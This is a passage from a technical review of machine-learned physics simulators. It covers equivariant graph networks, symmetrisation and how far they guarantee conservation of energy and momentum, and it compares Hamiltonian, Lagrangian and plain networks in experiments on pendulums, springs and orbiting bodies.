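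Conservation laws also restrict large systems far less than small ones. For the spring, a fixed energy confines the state to a curve, and only the timing remains free. A double pendulum has a four-dimensional phase space, and fixing its energy still leaves three dimensions. An isolated system of 20,000 particles has 120,000 position and momentum coordinates, and conserving energy, momentum and angular momentum removes only seven dimensions. A simulator of that system could conserve all seven quantities to machine precision and still put almost every particle in the wrong place.

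## Theory: what equivariant graph networks guarantee

A simulator of many particles needs a network that accepts any number of them in any order. Most such simulators are *graph networks*. A designer can build one so that shifting, rotating or renumbering the particles changes the predicted motion in exactly the matching way, whatever the weights. These symmetries alone do not guarantee any conservation law, and a network with all of them can still lose energy at every step. Momentum and angular momentum are conserved if the forces come from an invariant energy, or if the forces between pairs of particles have a restricted form.

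### Message passing

In a graph network each particle is a *node*, and an *edge* joins each pair that interacts, for instance every pair closer than some cutoff. Node i carries a list of numbers hᵢ, its *embedding*, which starts out as properties such as mass or type. One layer of the network then does three things:

1. For each edge, a small network φₑ computes a *message* mᵢⱼ from hᵢ, hⱼ and any properties aᵢⱼ of the edge, such as the product of two charges.
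2. Each node adds up its incoming messages.
3. A second small network φₕ computes the node's new embedding from the old one and the sum.

Stacking several layers lets information travel across several edges. Because all edges share φₑ, all nodes share φₕ, and a sum does not depend on the order of its terms, renumbering the particles only renumbers the outputs.

Rotations take more work to handle than shifts. The simulator of Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues can handle shifts by using relative positions, but it passes their x, y and z components straight into an ordinary network. Han, Huang and colleagues (2022) report in *Learning Physical Dynamics with Subequivariant Graph Neural Networks* that, after training on dominoes that fell from left to right, the simulator predicted that direction well but did poorly once they rotated the scene horizontally.

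### The EGNN update and its proof

The network in *E(n) Equivariant Graph Neural Networks*, known as EGNN, gives each node a position xᵢ as well as an embedding. One layer computes

mᵢⱼ = φₑ(hᵢ, hⱼ, ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖², aᵢⱼ)

xᵢ′ = xᵢ + C Σⱼ (xᵢ − xⱼ) φₓ(mᵢⱼ)

mᵢ = Σⱼ mᵢⱼ

hᵢ′ = φₕ(hᵢ, mᵢ).

The sums run over all other particles, φₓ is a small network that outputs one number, and C is 1 divided by the number of other particles. So each particle moves by learned amounts along the lines joining it to the others.

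To prove equivariance, we rotate or reflect the whole cloud with an orthogonal matrix Q and then shift it by t, so that each xᵢ becomes Qxᵢ + t. We then check the four lines in turn.

*Messages.* The shift cancels in each difference xᵢ − xⱼ, which becomes Q(xᵢ − xⱼ). Its squared length is (xᵢ − xⱼ)ᵀQᵀQ(xᵢ − xⱼ). Since QᵀQ is the identity, the length is unchanged. The other inputs to φₑ are also unchanged, so mᵢⱼ is too.

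Rotating the input positions by Q and shifting them by t changes the updated position to Qxᵢ + t + C Σⱼ Q(xᵢ − xⱼ)φₓ(mᵢⱼ). Factoring Q out of the sum gives Qxᵢ′ + t, which is the original updated position xᵢ′ rotated and shifted in the same way.

*Sums and embeddings.* The last two lines contain only quantities that have not changed, so mᵢ and hᵢ′ do not change either.

The next layer therefore starts from a rotated and shifted cloud with the same embeddings, and the argument repeats through every layer and every step of a rollout. The proof's only condition is that the initial embeddings contain no information about absolute position or direction. If a designer adds a compass heading to hᵢ, the proof fails at its first line.

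A second version of EGNN also takes velocities as input. It computes a new velocity vᵢ′ = φᵥ(hᵢ)vᵢ + C Σⱼ (xᵢ − xⱼ)φₓ(mᵢⱼ) and moves the particle to xᵢ + vᵢ′. Velocities rotate with the cloud but do not change when it is translated, and the same proof works.

### Tensor features and symmetrised networks

EGNN's embeddings are numbers that do not change under rotation. An older family of networks, which started with tensor field networks, also lets nodes carry directional features. A feature of order ℓ has 2ℓ + 1 components that mix in a known way under rotation. Order 0 is a number, order 1 is a vector, and order 2 is a set of five numbers that can describe how a neighbourhood stretches along different axes. As *Equivariant Graph Mechanics Networks with Constraints* (2022) explains, these networks build their filters from *spherical harmonics*, which are fixed functions of direction. They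 then combine features using fixed coefficients, so that the products also rotate correctly. For example, the nine products of the components of two vectors regroup into a number (the dot product), a vector (the cross product) and an order-2 feature. The learned weights only scale whole features, so no choice of weights can break the symmetry.

NequIP and MACE, two widely used networks for simulating atoms, belong to this family. MACE's messages also combine several neighbours at once. The extra features take computing time. *E(n) Equivariant Graph Neural Networks* reports that EGNN needed 6 milliseconds for 100 five-particle systems, while a tensor field network needed 34.

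Both families constrain every layer. Cornish (2024), in *Stochastic Neural Network Symmetrisation in Markov Categories*, contrasts them with *symmetrisation*, which takes an ordinary network f and wraps it so that the whole becomes equivariant. One way is to average over all transformations g in the group:

f̄(x) = average over g of g·f(g⁻¹·x).

Each term rotates the input by the inverse of g, runs the network and rotates the output by g. Rotating x only reorders the terms. For a small finite group, such as the 24 rotations of a cube, a program can compute the average exactly. The full set of rotations is infinite, so the program has to either sample it or use *frame averaging*, which averages over a few orientations derived from the input. *Equivariant Neural Simulators for Stochastic Spatiotemporal Dynamics* (Minartz, Poels and colleagues, 2023) uses frame averaging for orbiting bodies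 because EGNN trained less stably in that setting.

*Canonicalisation* avoids averaging by rotating each input to a single standard orientation. A rule picks a rotation r(x) that turns with the input, so that r(g·x) = g·r(x), and the output is r(x)·f(r(x)⁻¹·x). Replacing x with g·x therefore applies g to the output. In two dimensions, the rule could turn the cloud so that the particle farthest from the centre lies on the x-axis. If two particles are almost equally far out, a tiny movement can change which one the rule selects and make the output jump.

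Canonicalising a conservative force can also make it non-conservative. Suppose a network outputs the constant force (0, 1) for a particle in the plane. Like uniform gravity, this force is conservative. Canonicalise it for rotations about the origin: turn the particle onto the positive x-axis, apply the force, and turn back. The resulting force points anticlockwise with strength 1 everywhere, so it does 2πr of work on each anticlockwise circuit of radius r. Averaging the original force over rotations gives zero force, as does canonicalising the potential energy and then differentiating. A designer who wants both symmetry and energy conservation should therefore symmetrise the energy rather than the forces.

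### What follows for conservation

Equivariance does not guarantee conservation of energy, as a special case of EGNN's velocity version shows. If φᵥ always outputs 0.9 and φₓ always outputs zero, each step replaces v with 0.9v. This update respects rotations, since 0.9(Qv) = Q(0.9v), as well as shifts, reflections and renumbering of the particles. But a free particle, which should move at constant velocity, loses 19% of its kinetic energy at every step and has 12% left after ten. With 1.1 in place of 0.9, the energy grows by 21% per step.

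The laws of motion are the same in a steadily moving frame. Requiring a simulator to respect this symmetry too would exclude v → 0.9v, because 0.9(v + u) is not 0.9v + u for a nonzero frame velocity u, but it would still allow energy loss. For example, a simulator could shrink each particle's velocity relative to the system's average velocity. This respects the moving-frame symmetry and, if the masses are equal, conserves total momentum, but it removes energy from the relative motion.

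An invariant energy does better. Let V be a learned potential energy that depends on all the positions and does not change when the whole system shifts or rotates. EGNN can supply one if the designer leaves out the position update and adds up a number computed from each final embedding. The force on particle i is Fᵢ = −∂V/∂xᵢ. If every particle shifts by a small amount a, V changes by −a·ΣFᵢ. This must be zero for every a, so

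ΣFᵢ = 0.

If the system rotates by a small angle about an axis, with ω the vector along that axis whose length is the angle, particle i moves by ω × xᵢ and V changes by −ΣFᵢ·(ω × xᵢ) = −ω·Σ(xᵢ × Fᵢ). This must be zero for every ω, so

Σ(xᵢ × Fᵢ) = 0.

The net force and net torque are zero for any network weights. If the simulator divides the forces by the known masses, it conserves the true momentum and angular momentum in continuous time, whereas a Lagrangian network conserves learned versions of them. The energy the simulator conserves is still partly learned, because the potential V is learned and may be wrong.

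*Generalizing Convolutional Neural Networks for Equivariance to Lie Groups* (2020) points out that a symmetry has to be continuous to guarantee a conservation law. The energy x⁴ + y⁴ is unchanged by quarter turns, but at the point (2, 1) it produces a torque of 24 about the origin, so angular momentum is not conserved. Averaging an energy over the 24 rotations of a cube doesn't guarantee conservation of angular momentum either. In *Learning the dynamics of a one-dimensional plasma model with graph neural networks* (2023), building reflection symmetry, which is discrete, into the simulator brought no relevant gain in energy conservation, and results got worse far outside the training data.

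Many simulators output forces or accelerations directly, partly to avoid the computation needed to differentiate an energy. Bigi, Langer and Ceriotti (2025), in *The dark side of the forces*, note that these simulators are not guaranteed to conserve energy or momentum, even if they are equivariant. Müller observes that, for the same reason, the particle simulator of Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues has no exactly conserved quantity. Subtracting the net force and torque from each prediction is a simple repair, but it does not restore energy conservation.

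EGNN's position update shows how direct forces can fail to conserve momentum. As a force law, the update is Fᵢ = Σⱼ (xᵢ − xⱼ)wᵢⱼ, where wᵢⱼ = φₓ(mᵢⱼ). Each term is *central*, acting along the line between the two particles. But φₑ treats its first and second arguments differently, so wᵢⱼ need not equal wⱼᵢ. If they differ, the centre of mass of an isolated pair accelerates, as in the earlier two-particle example.

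One remedy, in *Learning to Simulate Unseen Physical Systems with Graph Neural Networks* (2022), is to make the message in one direction the negative of the message in the other. If the force on each particle is the sum of its messages, the total force is then zero. Applying a further nonlinear network after the sum would break this cancellation. Zero torque also requires the forces to be central, meaning that they act along the line between the particles. If two particles sit side by side and the forces push one up and the other equally down, momentum is conserved but the pair starts to spin.

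*Momentum-Conserving Graph Neural Networks for Deformable Objects* (Wang, Numerow and colleagues, 2026) builds both conditions into its network. The network outputs one number per edge, and the program applies impulses of that size to the two ends, in opposite directions along the edge. These impulses cannot bend a flat sheet of cloth out of its plane, so the network outputs a second number per edge, which sets the size of impulses that change the angle between neighbouring triangles. Edge lengths and angles do not change when the whole object moves rigidly, so impulses along their gradients have no net force or torque, by the argument just given for V. The program applies gravity and contact in a separate step. The design does not guarantee energy conservation, and the training objective comes from implicit Euler, the integrator that made the spring's swing die away.

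Forces that are equal, opposite and central may still fail to conserve energy if they depend on a third particle. Suppose particles 1 and 2 attract each other with force 1 when particle 3 is near and force 2 when it is far, and no force acts on particle 3. The pair is pulled apart by one unit while particle 3 is near, particle 3 moves away, the pair closes up, and particle 3 returns. The attraction does −1 unit of work as the pair separates and +2 as it closes, so each cycle creates one unit of energy. EGNN allows this because its messages can carry information from the whole graph. A force that depends only on the distance between two particles and their fixed types does derive from an energy, but such a law is too simple for most materials.

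### Simulators that output probabilities

Some systems are random, or depend on things that the state leaves out. A simulator can then output a probability distribution over the next state. The mathematical object for this is a *Markov kernel* k, a rule that assigns to each input x a distribution k(dy|x) over outputs y. Cornish calls a kernel equivariant if

k(dy|g·x) = g·k(dy|x),

where the right side is the distribution of g·y when y comes from k(dy|x). Rotating the input must rotate the whole distribution, but an individual sample need not match its rotated counterpart.

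If a round pencil is balanced on its tip, rotating it about the vertical doesn't change its state. The output of a deterministic equivariant simulator must therefore also be unchanged by the rotation, so the simulated pencil must stay upright forever. A random simulator can let the pencil fall and still be equivariant if every direction is equally likely.

Minartz and colleagues prove that an equivariant distribution for one step gives an equivariant distribution over whole trajectories. Their simulator encodes the state, draws a hidden random variable, and decodes both into the next state. The result applies to this simulator if the encoder and decoder are equivariant and the distribution of the hidden variable either stays the same when the state is transformed or transforms with it.

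Cornish's theory covers deterministic and random networks together by using category theory. A *category* consists of objects and arrows between them. Arrows can follow one another, and each object has an arrow that does nothing. Sets with functions as arrows form a category, and so do spaces of outcomes with Markov kernels as arrows. A *Markov category* adds rules for running arrows side by side and for copying and discarding information. A theorem proved from those rules alone then applies to both examples. Cornish uses this to describe every possible way of symmetrising a network, and *Neural Network Symmetrisation in Concrete Settings* (2024) turns the result into a recipe:

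1. Draw a transformation g at random from a distribution that transforms with the input.
2. Apply g⁻¹ to the input and draw y from the ordinary network.
3. Output g·y.

A uniform distribution works for rotations. Shifts have no uniform distribution because space is unbounded, so the program can subtract the centre of the cloud instead. If the first step always gives the same g for the same input, the recipe is canonicalisation. Averaging the outputs recovers the deterministic averaging methods, but the average may not be a possible outcome. For example, the average position of the pencil's top end after a fall is directly above or at the tip, where the top end of a fallen pencil never lies.

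Random symmetrisation makes the distribution symmetric but does not enforce conservation laws in individual runs. Suppose a network simulates a free particle correctly except that it adds 0.01 to the velocity along x at each step. If a new uniformly random rotation is used at each step, the error becomes a push of 0.01 in a random direction. For a particle that starts at rest, the average momentum stays at zero, but the average squared speed grows by 0.0001 per step, so a typical speed after 10,000 steps is 1. An auditor who checks only the average momentum over many runs would miss the error, even though the average kinetic energy rises steadily.

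### Where the symmetry fails

A network with full rotation symmetry cannot make a ball fall from rest if the ball is the only object in the state. The ball looks the same from every direction, so the network must give it zero acceleration. With gravity, the only rotations and reflections that remain symmetries are those that keep the vertical direction fixed. Han and colleagues build in only these symmetries by adding the gravity vector to the inputs. Their function computes the inner product of each pair of input vectors, passes these numbers to an ordinary network, and uses the network's outputs as coefficients to combine the vectors. They prove that functions of this form can approximate any function with the remaining symmetries.

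Under gravity, a ball falls the same way from any height, so its motion respects vertical shifts. Its potential energy, weight times height, still changes with the shift. A shift-invariant V always gives zero net force, so it cannot represent gravity, but a model that predicts force directly can do so and still be shift-invariant.

Walls break the symmetry unless they are part of the state and move with the particles. *E(n) Equivariant Graph Neural Networks* avoids this in its charged-particle test by removing the boxes that confined the particles in an earlier version. A square grid keeps only some symmetries, because it maps onto itself when shifted by whole squares or turned by 90 degrees, but not when turned by 30 degrees. For biological cells on a grid, Minartz and colleagues built in symmetry only under shifts and renumbering of the biological cells.

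Even a network that is provably equivariant is equivariant on a real computer only up to rounding error. Near the value 1,000, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are about 0.00006 apart. If two particles there are 0.001 apart, rounding can change their separation by 6%, while near the origin the error would be negligible. Adding the same messages in a different order also changes the last digits of the sum. These differences grow in a chaotic system, and if they double every 10 steps, a relative difference of 10⁻⁷ reaches about 100% after about 230 steps. A rollout and its rotated copy can then disagree completely even though the architecture is equivariant, so an auditor should compare them over one step or a short run.

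### The cost of a wrong symmetry

*Approximately Equivariant Networks for Imperfectly Symmetric Dynamics* (2022) states that an equivariant network's error is at least proportional to the amount by which the true function breaks the symmetry. A short argument gives the factor for rotations. Let f be the true function and F the network. Because F(g·x) = g·F(x),

f(g·x) − g·f(x) = [f(g·x) − F(g·x)] − g·[f(x) − F(x)].

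Rotation preserves length, so if the left side reaches size ε, at least one of the network's two errors is ε/2 or more. Suppose a steady wind, which is not in the state, accelerates every particle eastwards by 0.1. For a half turn, the left side is 0.2, so the worst error is at least 0.1. A network that ignores the wind has an error of exactly 0.1, and training cannot reduce the worst error below that.

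In *A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023) prove a lower bound on an equivariant network's error that accounts for how often each input occurs. If the true function is equivariant, its outputs for all rotated copies of an input agree once they are turned back to a common orientation. If they disagree, the best an equivariant network can do is output their average, weighted by frequency. Its smallest possible mean squared error is then the variance around that average. They tested a bound of this kind on a robot arm whose controller treated left and right as mirror images, which is correct for stacking blocks but not for sorting one kind to the left and another to the right. If a fraction c of the tasks is stacking, the best possible success rate is 0.5 + 0.5c, and the measured rates followed it closely.

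The bound is zero if the mirrored scenes never occur in the data, but the false symmetry can still reduce performance. In another sorting test, the left and right sides had different shades of grey, so no scene was the mirror image of another. The controller had to learn to tell the sides apart by their shades, and it succeeded 71.5% of the time, compared with 99.5% for an ordinary network.

An equivariant network passes a rotation test by construction, so rotating an input and checking the output cannot reveal a wrongly imposed symmetry. To find that error, the auditor has to compare the network's predictions with real data from several orientations. If the true symmetry is only approximate, the designer can instead train an ordinary network on rotated copies of the data. *How unconstrained machine-learning models learn physical symmetries* (Domina, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) reports that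 networks trained this way can come close to equivariance.

A compromise is to allow symmetry violations but limit their size. In *Tunable Soft Equivariance with Guarantees*, Rahman, Lim and colleagues (2026) split a layer's weights into components according to how strongly a small transformation affects them, and discard those above a cutoff b. For a layer with a single output that should not change under rotations in the plane, the relative violation is at most πb plus a remainder from the approximation. They tested the method mainly on images and pedestrian paths. The bound covers a single layer, so in a simulator the violations could still build up across layers and over the steps of a rollout.

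## Controlled experiments on pendulums, springs and orbiting bodies

The conservation proofs hold even for untrained networks, so only experiments can show how much a Hamiltonian or Lagrangian design helps after training. The cleanest experiments use systems whose true energy has a known formula, such as pendulums, springs and orbiting bodies. On these systems, a Hamiltonian or Lagrangian network usually ends a long rollout with a smaller energy error than a plain network. But the ratio between the two errors ranges from less than 2 to more than 1,000, and researchers disagree about whether energy conservation causes the improvement.

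### Early comparisons

Greydanus and colleagues trained a Hamiltonian network and a plain network of the same depth and width on each of several systems. The plain network output the rates of change directly. They measured both networks' error in predicting the rates of change in held-out data (the test loss) and the mean squared difference between true and predicted energy along a rollout. The table gives the results in thousandths.

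| System | Test loss, plain | Test loss, Hamiltonian | Energy error, plain | Energy error, Hamiltonian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass on a spring | 37 | 36 | 170 | 0.38 |
| Ideal pendulum | 35 | 36 | 42 | 25 |
| Real pendulum | 2.2 | 6.0 | 390 | 14 |
| Two orbiting bodies | 0.030 | 0.0028 | 63 | 0.039 |
| Three orbiting bodies | 380 | 490 | 110,000 | 42 |

On the spring, the two networks fit the held-out rates equally well, but their energy errors differ by a factor of about 450. The spring and ideal-pendulum data included added noise, which probably accounts for nearly all of both networks' losses and hides any difference in fit.

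On the ideal pendulum, the Hamiltonian network's energy error is only 40% lower. *Kolmogorov-Arnold Representation for Symplectic Learning* (2025) reports a similar gap on the same kind of pendulum, 41.2 against 28.8, so the small benefit was not limited to one training run. The shape of the energy contours may explain why the benefit is small. The spring's contours are circles, and they remain circles if noise blurs the learned energy equally in all directions, so the mass follows the right path at the wrong speed. The same blurring changes the shape of the pendulum's contours because they aren't circles.

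The real pendulum loses a little energy to friction, which a Hamiltonian network can't represent. That network's error on the held-out rates of change was almost three times the plain network's, but its energy error was 28 times smaller. An auditor who checked only energy would therefore prefer the network that fits the rates less well. With three orbiting bodies, both networks performed poorly, and the uncertainty in each test loss was about as large as the loss itself.

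Cranmer and colleagues ran a similar comparison on a double pendulum, in which one pendulum hangs from another and the motion can be chaotic. They trained a Lagrangian network and a plain network on 600,000 random states, and the two reached nearly the same loss, 0.073 and 0.074. They ran each network for 100 steps from 40 starting states. The average energy error, as a share of the largest potential energy, was 0.4% for the Lagrangian network and 8% for the plain one. They also confirmed that coordinates matter in a second experiment, where a Lagrangian network learned the motion of a particle near the speed of light from its position and velocity. A Hamiltonian network failed with the same inputs because velocity is not the canonical momentum in that system.

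### Matching everything but the structure

In *A matched-integrator evaluation of Hamiltonian neural networks on pendulum and Kepler dynamics*, Kemunto, Gaba and Tewe (2026) repeated the pendulum test without noise and with tighter controls. Their two networks had almost the same number of weights and learned from the same trajectories. For rollouts, both used fourth-order Runge–Kutta (RK4), a standard general-purpose integrator, with a step of 0.01. With the true equations, this integrator changes the energy by only about 10⁻¹¹, so nearly all the energy drift came from the networks. The figures comparing the networks are averages over five training runs.

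The Hamiltonian network's mean squared error on the rates was about 10⁻⁷, and the plain network's was 1.8 times larger. At time 2, a third of a swing, the plain network's energy drift was also 1.8 times larger. It kept growing after that, roughly in proportion to time in the later stages, while the Hamiltonian network's drift stopped growing by time 5. At time 100, after about 16 swings, the plain network's drift was 42 times larger. A longer test would presumably have given a larger ratio, so the ratio depends as much on the length of the test as on the networks.

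This pattern is consistent with the two drift bounds, one of which grows with time while the other is fixed. The Hamiltonian network's drift levelled off at about 0.0002, which was also the largest error in its learned energy on a grid of states.

The advantage was smaller for a body orbiting a fixed centre in three dimensions. After about 1.6 orbits, the Hamiltonian network had one eighth of the plain network's energy drift and one quarter of its drift in angular momentum, which neither design conserves by construction. The Hamiltonian network's trajectories were still inaccurate, with a mean squared error of 0.61 on orbits that started at a radius of 0.9 to 1.4.

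Two further results show limits to the benefits of the Hamiltonian structure. With only 8 training trajectories for the pendulum, the plain network predicted the rates twice as well as the Hamiltonian one, though it did worse with 16 or more. Kemunto and colleagues also tried velocity Verlet on the Hamiltonian network from only one of the five training runs. This integrator is symplectic when the energy splits into a momentum part and a position part, but the learned energy did not split this way, and the drift at time 100 was 2.7 times larger than with RK4.

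### Taking a Hamiltonian network apart

A Hamiltonian network differs from a plain one in several ways, and Gruver and colleagues tried to find out which difference matters. They used chains of pendulums, described by angles, and spring pendulums, described by Cartesian coordinates. Their baseline was a neural ODE, which has no energy function. They ran rollouts 20 times as long as the training trajectories and took the geometric mean of the relative error over time.

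The Hamiltonian networks gave better rollouts than the neural ODEs. But when Gruver and colleagues plotted each model's energy error against its rollout error, both kinds of network lay around the same line, meaning that a Hamiltonian network and a neural ODE with equally accurate trajectories violated energy conservation about equally.

That comparison doesn't settle the cause, because if conserving energy makes a rollout accurate, comparing only equally accurate rollouts hides the benefit. Energy error also doesn't always follow rollout error, as the earlier example of a spring that runs too fast shows.

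To address the cause more directly, Gruver and colleagues ran a second experiment in which they added a penalty to a neural ODE's training loss. The penalty pushed the network towards Hamiltonian motion without making it learn an energy. It did so by penalizing violations of a symmetry condition on the derivatives of the field of rates, which holds exactly when the field comes from some Hamiltonian. For one position and one momentum, the condition is zero divergence. Even at the best penalty weight, long rollouts improved negligibly. In systems with more than a couple of degrees of freedom, the networks that came closest to satisfying the condition tended to predict worse. However, a penalty still leaves small violations, which can add up over a rollout.

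*Second-order structure* did help. A plain neural ODE learns the rates of change of position and velocity separately. A second-order model sets the rate of change of position equal to the velocity and learns only the acceleration. For the spring, this rules out errors such as dq/dt = v + 0.01q, which would add energy at a rate of 0.01q². The model can still learn an acceleration of −q + 0.01v, which adds energy at a rate of 0.01v², so second-order structure does not guarantee any conservation law.

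With this change, neural ODEs came close to Hamiltonian networks on many of the systems. Hamiltonian networks also improved when designers wrote the energy as ½pᵀM(q)⁻¹p + V(q), which builds in a similar restriction because forces then affect only the momentum. Much of the benefit that earlier researchers had credited to conservation may therefore come from this simpler assumption.

A gap remained for the pendulum chains, and Gruver and colleagues traced it to the coordinates. For a double pendulum with unit masses and lengths, the kinetic energy in terms of the angles θ and angular velocities ω is

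ω₁² + ½ω₂² + ω₁ω₂ cos(θ₁ − θ₂).

The accelerations are much more complicated than the energy. They are fractions with 2 − cos²(θ₁ − θ₂) in the denominator and several products of sines, cosines and squared velocities in the numerator. A network that learns the energy therefore fits a simpler function, and automatic differentiation produces the accelerations from it. For spring pendulums in Cartesian coordinates, where both functions are about equally simple, the two approaches performed equally well or the second-order neural ODE did slightly better.

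However, the plain neural ODE did best on two of three additional systems, a pendulum among magnets and a spinning rotor. Gruver and colleagues suspect that Hamiltonian networks are hard to train on such complex systems.

### Three bodies over 2,000 steps

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Conservation Buys Stability and Factoring Buys Counterfactuals in Physical World Models*, reached a more favourable verdict on energy conservation. They simulated three bodies moving in a plane under gravity, softened so that the force stays finite when two bodies meet. Five models with about 138,000 weights each learned to predict a single step, and the test ran them for 2,000 steps, 100 times the length of a training trajectory:

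- a plain network that output the change in state;
- two copies of that network, trained with a penalty on any change in the true energy, at weights of 1 and 100;
- a neural ODE using RK4;
- a *symplectic model*, which learned a Hamiltonian of the form T(p) + V(q) and advanced the state with leapfrog, a symplectic integrator.

The next table gives the change in true energy as a multiple of its starting value, so 1 means a change of 100%. The figures are medians over 64 test trajectories, averaged over three training runs. The last column counts rollouts in which the numbers overflowed or became undefined.

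| Model | 100 steps | 500 steps | 1,000 steps | 2,000 steps | Failed, of 192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 2.6 | over 10,000 | over 10,000 | over 10,000 | 61 |
| Energy penalty, weight 1 | 3.3 | over 10,000 | over 10,000 | over 10,000 | 123 |
| Energy penalty, weight 100 | 0.011 | 0.33 | 56 | 115 to over 10,000 | 0 |
| Neural ODE | 0.08 | 1,800 | over 10,000 | over 10,000 | 0 |
| Symplectic model | 0.40 | 2.7 | 4.3 | 7.1 | 0 |

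At 2,000 steps the symplectic model did far better than the others, but its energy error of 710% was too large to count as conservation in any useful sense. Its squared trajectory error was 10 to 14 times the variance of the true motion, so always guessing the average state would have been more accurate. These results are hard to reconcile with the abstract's claim that such rollouts stay "physically meaningful". The drift was also still rising, and grew by two thirds between steps 1,000 and 2,000. The symplectic guarantee covers only the learned energy, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the model does not guarantee that the true energy stays bounded.

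The ranking also depends on the number of steps simulated. At 100 steps, the neural ODE's energy drift was one-fifth of the symplectic model's. The heavily penalised network drifted even less and still had the lowest drift at 500 steps. For a planner that looks only 100 steps ahead, either would conserve energy better than the symplectic model. The heavy penalty kept energy nearly constant at first but did not prevent the drift from growing later.

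The size of the symplectic model's drift is uncertain. A second table in the same paper lists 3.9 at 2,000 steps instead of 7.1, and the appendix gives no reason for the difference. According to the appendix, the learning rate was chosen separately for each training run in the five-model comparison, and other comparisons used "experiment-specific budgets", so the two figures probably come from separately trained networks with different settings. A fair summary is a drift of roughly 400% to 700%.

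### A law the training data never showed

A planner may need to know what would happen if a physical parameter changed. Wang and colleagues tested whether a learned simulator could predict this by training only on attractive gravity, with a positive coupling constant G, and then making G negative so that the bodies repel. They checked whether each 150-step rollout was closer to the true repulsive motion or to the attractive motion from the same start.

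The symplectic model received G as an input, but its rollouts stayed closer to attractive motion than to repulsive motion at every negative value tested. Enforcing energy conservation could not correct this, because repelling bodies conserve energy just as attracting ones do. The training data also did not determine how the model should extrapolate to negative G. The error rose with more training data, from 0.76 with 32 trajectories to 2.67 with 512, where 1 is the error from always guessing the average state.

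A modified version, the *factored* model, followed the repulsive motion every time, with errors of 0.03 to 0.18. Its potential energy is G·U(q), and the network learns only U. The force is −G∇U, so reversing the sign of G reverses the force whatever the network's weights are. The network still has to learn an accurate U, but the designer built in the reversal. The success is therefore evidence about the learned U and the designer's assumption, but it doesn't show that the network learned how gravity depends on G.

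Ordinary testing may not reveal that the factored model's assumption is wrong. In one experiment, the true force depended on G², so changing the sign of G should have had no effect. The factored model fitted the training conditions almost as well as when its assumption was correct, with an error of 0.014 compared with 0.010. But when the sign of G changed, it wrongly predicted a reversal, with an error of 0.343. A model with G² built in had an error of 0.022 on the same test.

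Wang and colleagues also argue the converse, that factoring lets a model follow the changed law but does not make it stable. Their main table illustrates this with a graph network whose long rollouts diverged. However, the appendix does not count that network's result as a validated success, because once a rollout has diverged, it is meaningless to compare how close it is to two trajectories. Better evidence comes from a simpler experiment on coupled oscillators, which tested factored and unfactored models in both Hamiltonian and unrestricted forms. At a negative coupling never seen in training, the factored models had errors of about 0.004 and the unfactored ones about 0.99. Training on both signs of G also taught a plain network to follow both laws, but its long rollouts still diverged.

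### Why the results disagree

Gruver and colleagues found that conservation explains little of a Hamiltonian network's advantage, but Wang and colleagues found that long rollouts stay stable because of it. Neither group ran its models on the other's systems, so we can only infer from the published numbers how the two findings might be reconciled.

The choice of metric accounts for part of the conflict. In the three-body experiment, the model with the smallest energy error at 2,000 steps also had the smallest trajectory error, and the models with enormous energy errors had enormous trajectory errors, which agrees with the finding that energy error tracks rollout error. But the two groups summarised rollouts differently. A geometric mean over time gives little weight to a late failure. For example, if the relative error is 0.001 for the first half of a rollout and 10 for the second half, the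 geometric mean is only 0.1. Wang and colleagues report the drift at fixed times, where a late failure shows in full.

A longer horizon can't be the whole explanation. Gruver and colleagues ran rollouts to 20 times the training length, and in the three-body test the neural ODE's energy error was already hundreds of times larger than the symplectic model's at 25 times (500 steps). The systems may matter more. Three bodies can pass close to each other, where a small error in position causes a large error in force, and a model that enters unfamiliar states has nothing to return it to familiar ones. Gruver and colleagues also trained on short trajectories, while Wang and colleagues trained on single steps. In a side experiment on the factored model, training on short rollouts more than halved the drift at 2,000 steps.

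The choice of integrator seems to be a minor factor. Kemunto and colleagues used RK4 for both pendulum networks, and the Hamiltonian one still drifted far less. In the coupled-oscillator experiment, Wang and colleagues tried leapfrog, RK4 and the implicit midpoint rule at three step sizes each, and the gap between Hamiltonian and unrestricted models persisted. The three-body table alone can't separate the effects of structure and integrator, because its neural ODE and symplectic model differ in both.

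The oscillator experiment also suggests why conservation sometimes matters so much. The experimenters added a small false component to the training forces that does net work around a closed loop. An unrestricted model can learn this component and then gains or loses energy on every cycle, but a Hamiltonian model can't represent it. With the false component, the largest energy errors were about 0.3 for the unrestricted models and less than 0.001 for the Hamiltonian ones. Without it, the errors were 0.002 and 0.0007. Gruver and colleagues used exactly conservative simulated systems, so the Hamiltonian networks may have had little to correct.

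Some of the symplectic model's advantage on the three-body problem may have nothing to do with conservation. The model's energy has the form T(p) + V(q), so its positions change only through momentum and its forces depend only on position. This is close to the second-order structure that Gruver and colleagues credit, and Wang and colleagues describe no such restriction on their neural ODE. Running a second-order neural ODE for 2,000 steps on the same three bodies would help separate the effect of this structure from that of conservation.

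Kemunto and colleagues' pendulum experiment avoids this confound because neither network had second-order structure. The Hamiltonian network's drift still stopped growing, while the plain network's kept growing. This is the clearest evidence that learning an energy can by itself stop drift from growing, though only for a system with one position and one momentum.

### What small, closed, fully observed systems leave out

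Energy error captures most of what can go wrong in a single pendulum, but far less in a larger system, whose energy can also be harder to learn. Li, Yang and Allen-Blanchette (2026), in *Improving Hamiltonian Learning through Local Energy Decomposition*, studied this difficulty in chains of masses joined by springs. They added a rapidly varying force 0.5·sin(ks), where s is the stretch of a spring. Its energy is (0.5/k)(1 − cos ks). At k = 50 this energy is a ripple only 0.02 high, but the force still reaches 0.5. Ordinary networks learn smooth functions more readily than ripples, so a Hamiltonian network can have a nearly correct energy and badly wrong forces. Building the energy from small functions shared along the chain gave more accurate forces and rollouts. It also worked better at energies outside the training range, where standard Hamiltonian networks lost accuracy.

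Rapid variation in time causes a similar problem. *Frequency-Structured Hamiltonian Neural Network for Multi-Timescale Dynamics* (Li, Yang and Allen-Blanchette, 2026) addresses it by training parts of the energy on progressively smoothed versions of each trajectory. In both cases, the standard Hamiltonian network already conserves its learned energy, and the improvement comes from learning a better one.

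Most of the experiments also use closed systems, which neither lose nor gain energy. Hamiltonian networks fitted the simulated walking robots poorly. Gruver and colleagues found that plain neural ODEs predicted better on these robots and second-order neural ODEs did best. When Wang and colleagues added drag to the three-body system, their conserving models lost almost no energy. A port-Hamiltonian model, which allows for friction, lost energy at 42% of the true rate under weak drag and 69% under strong drag.

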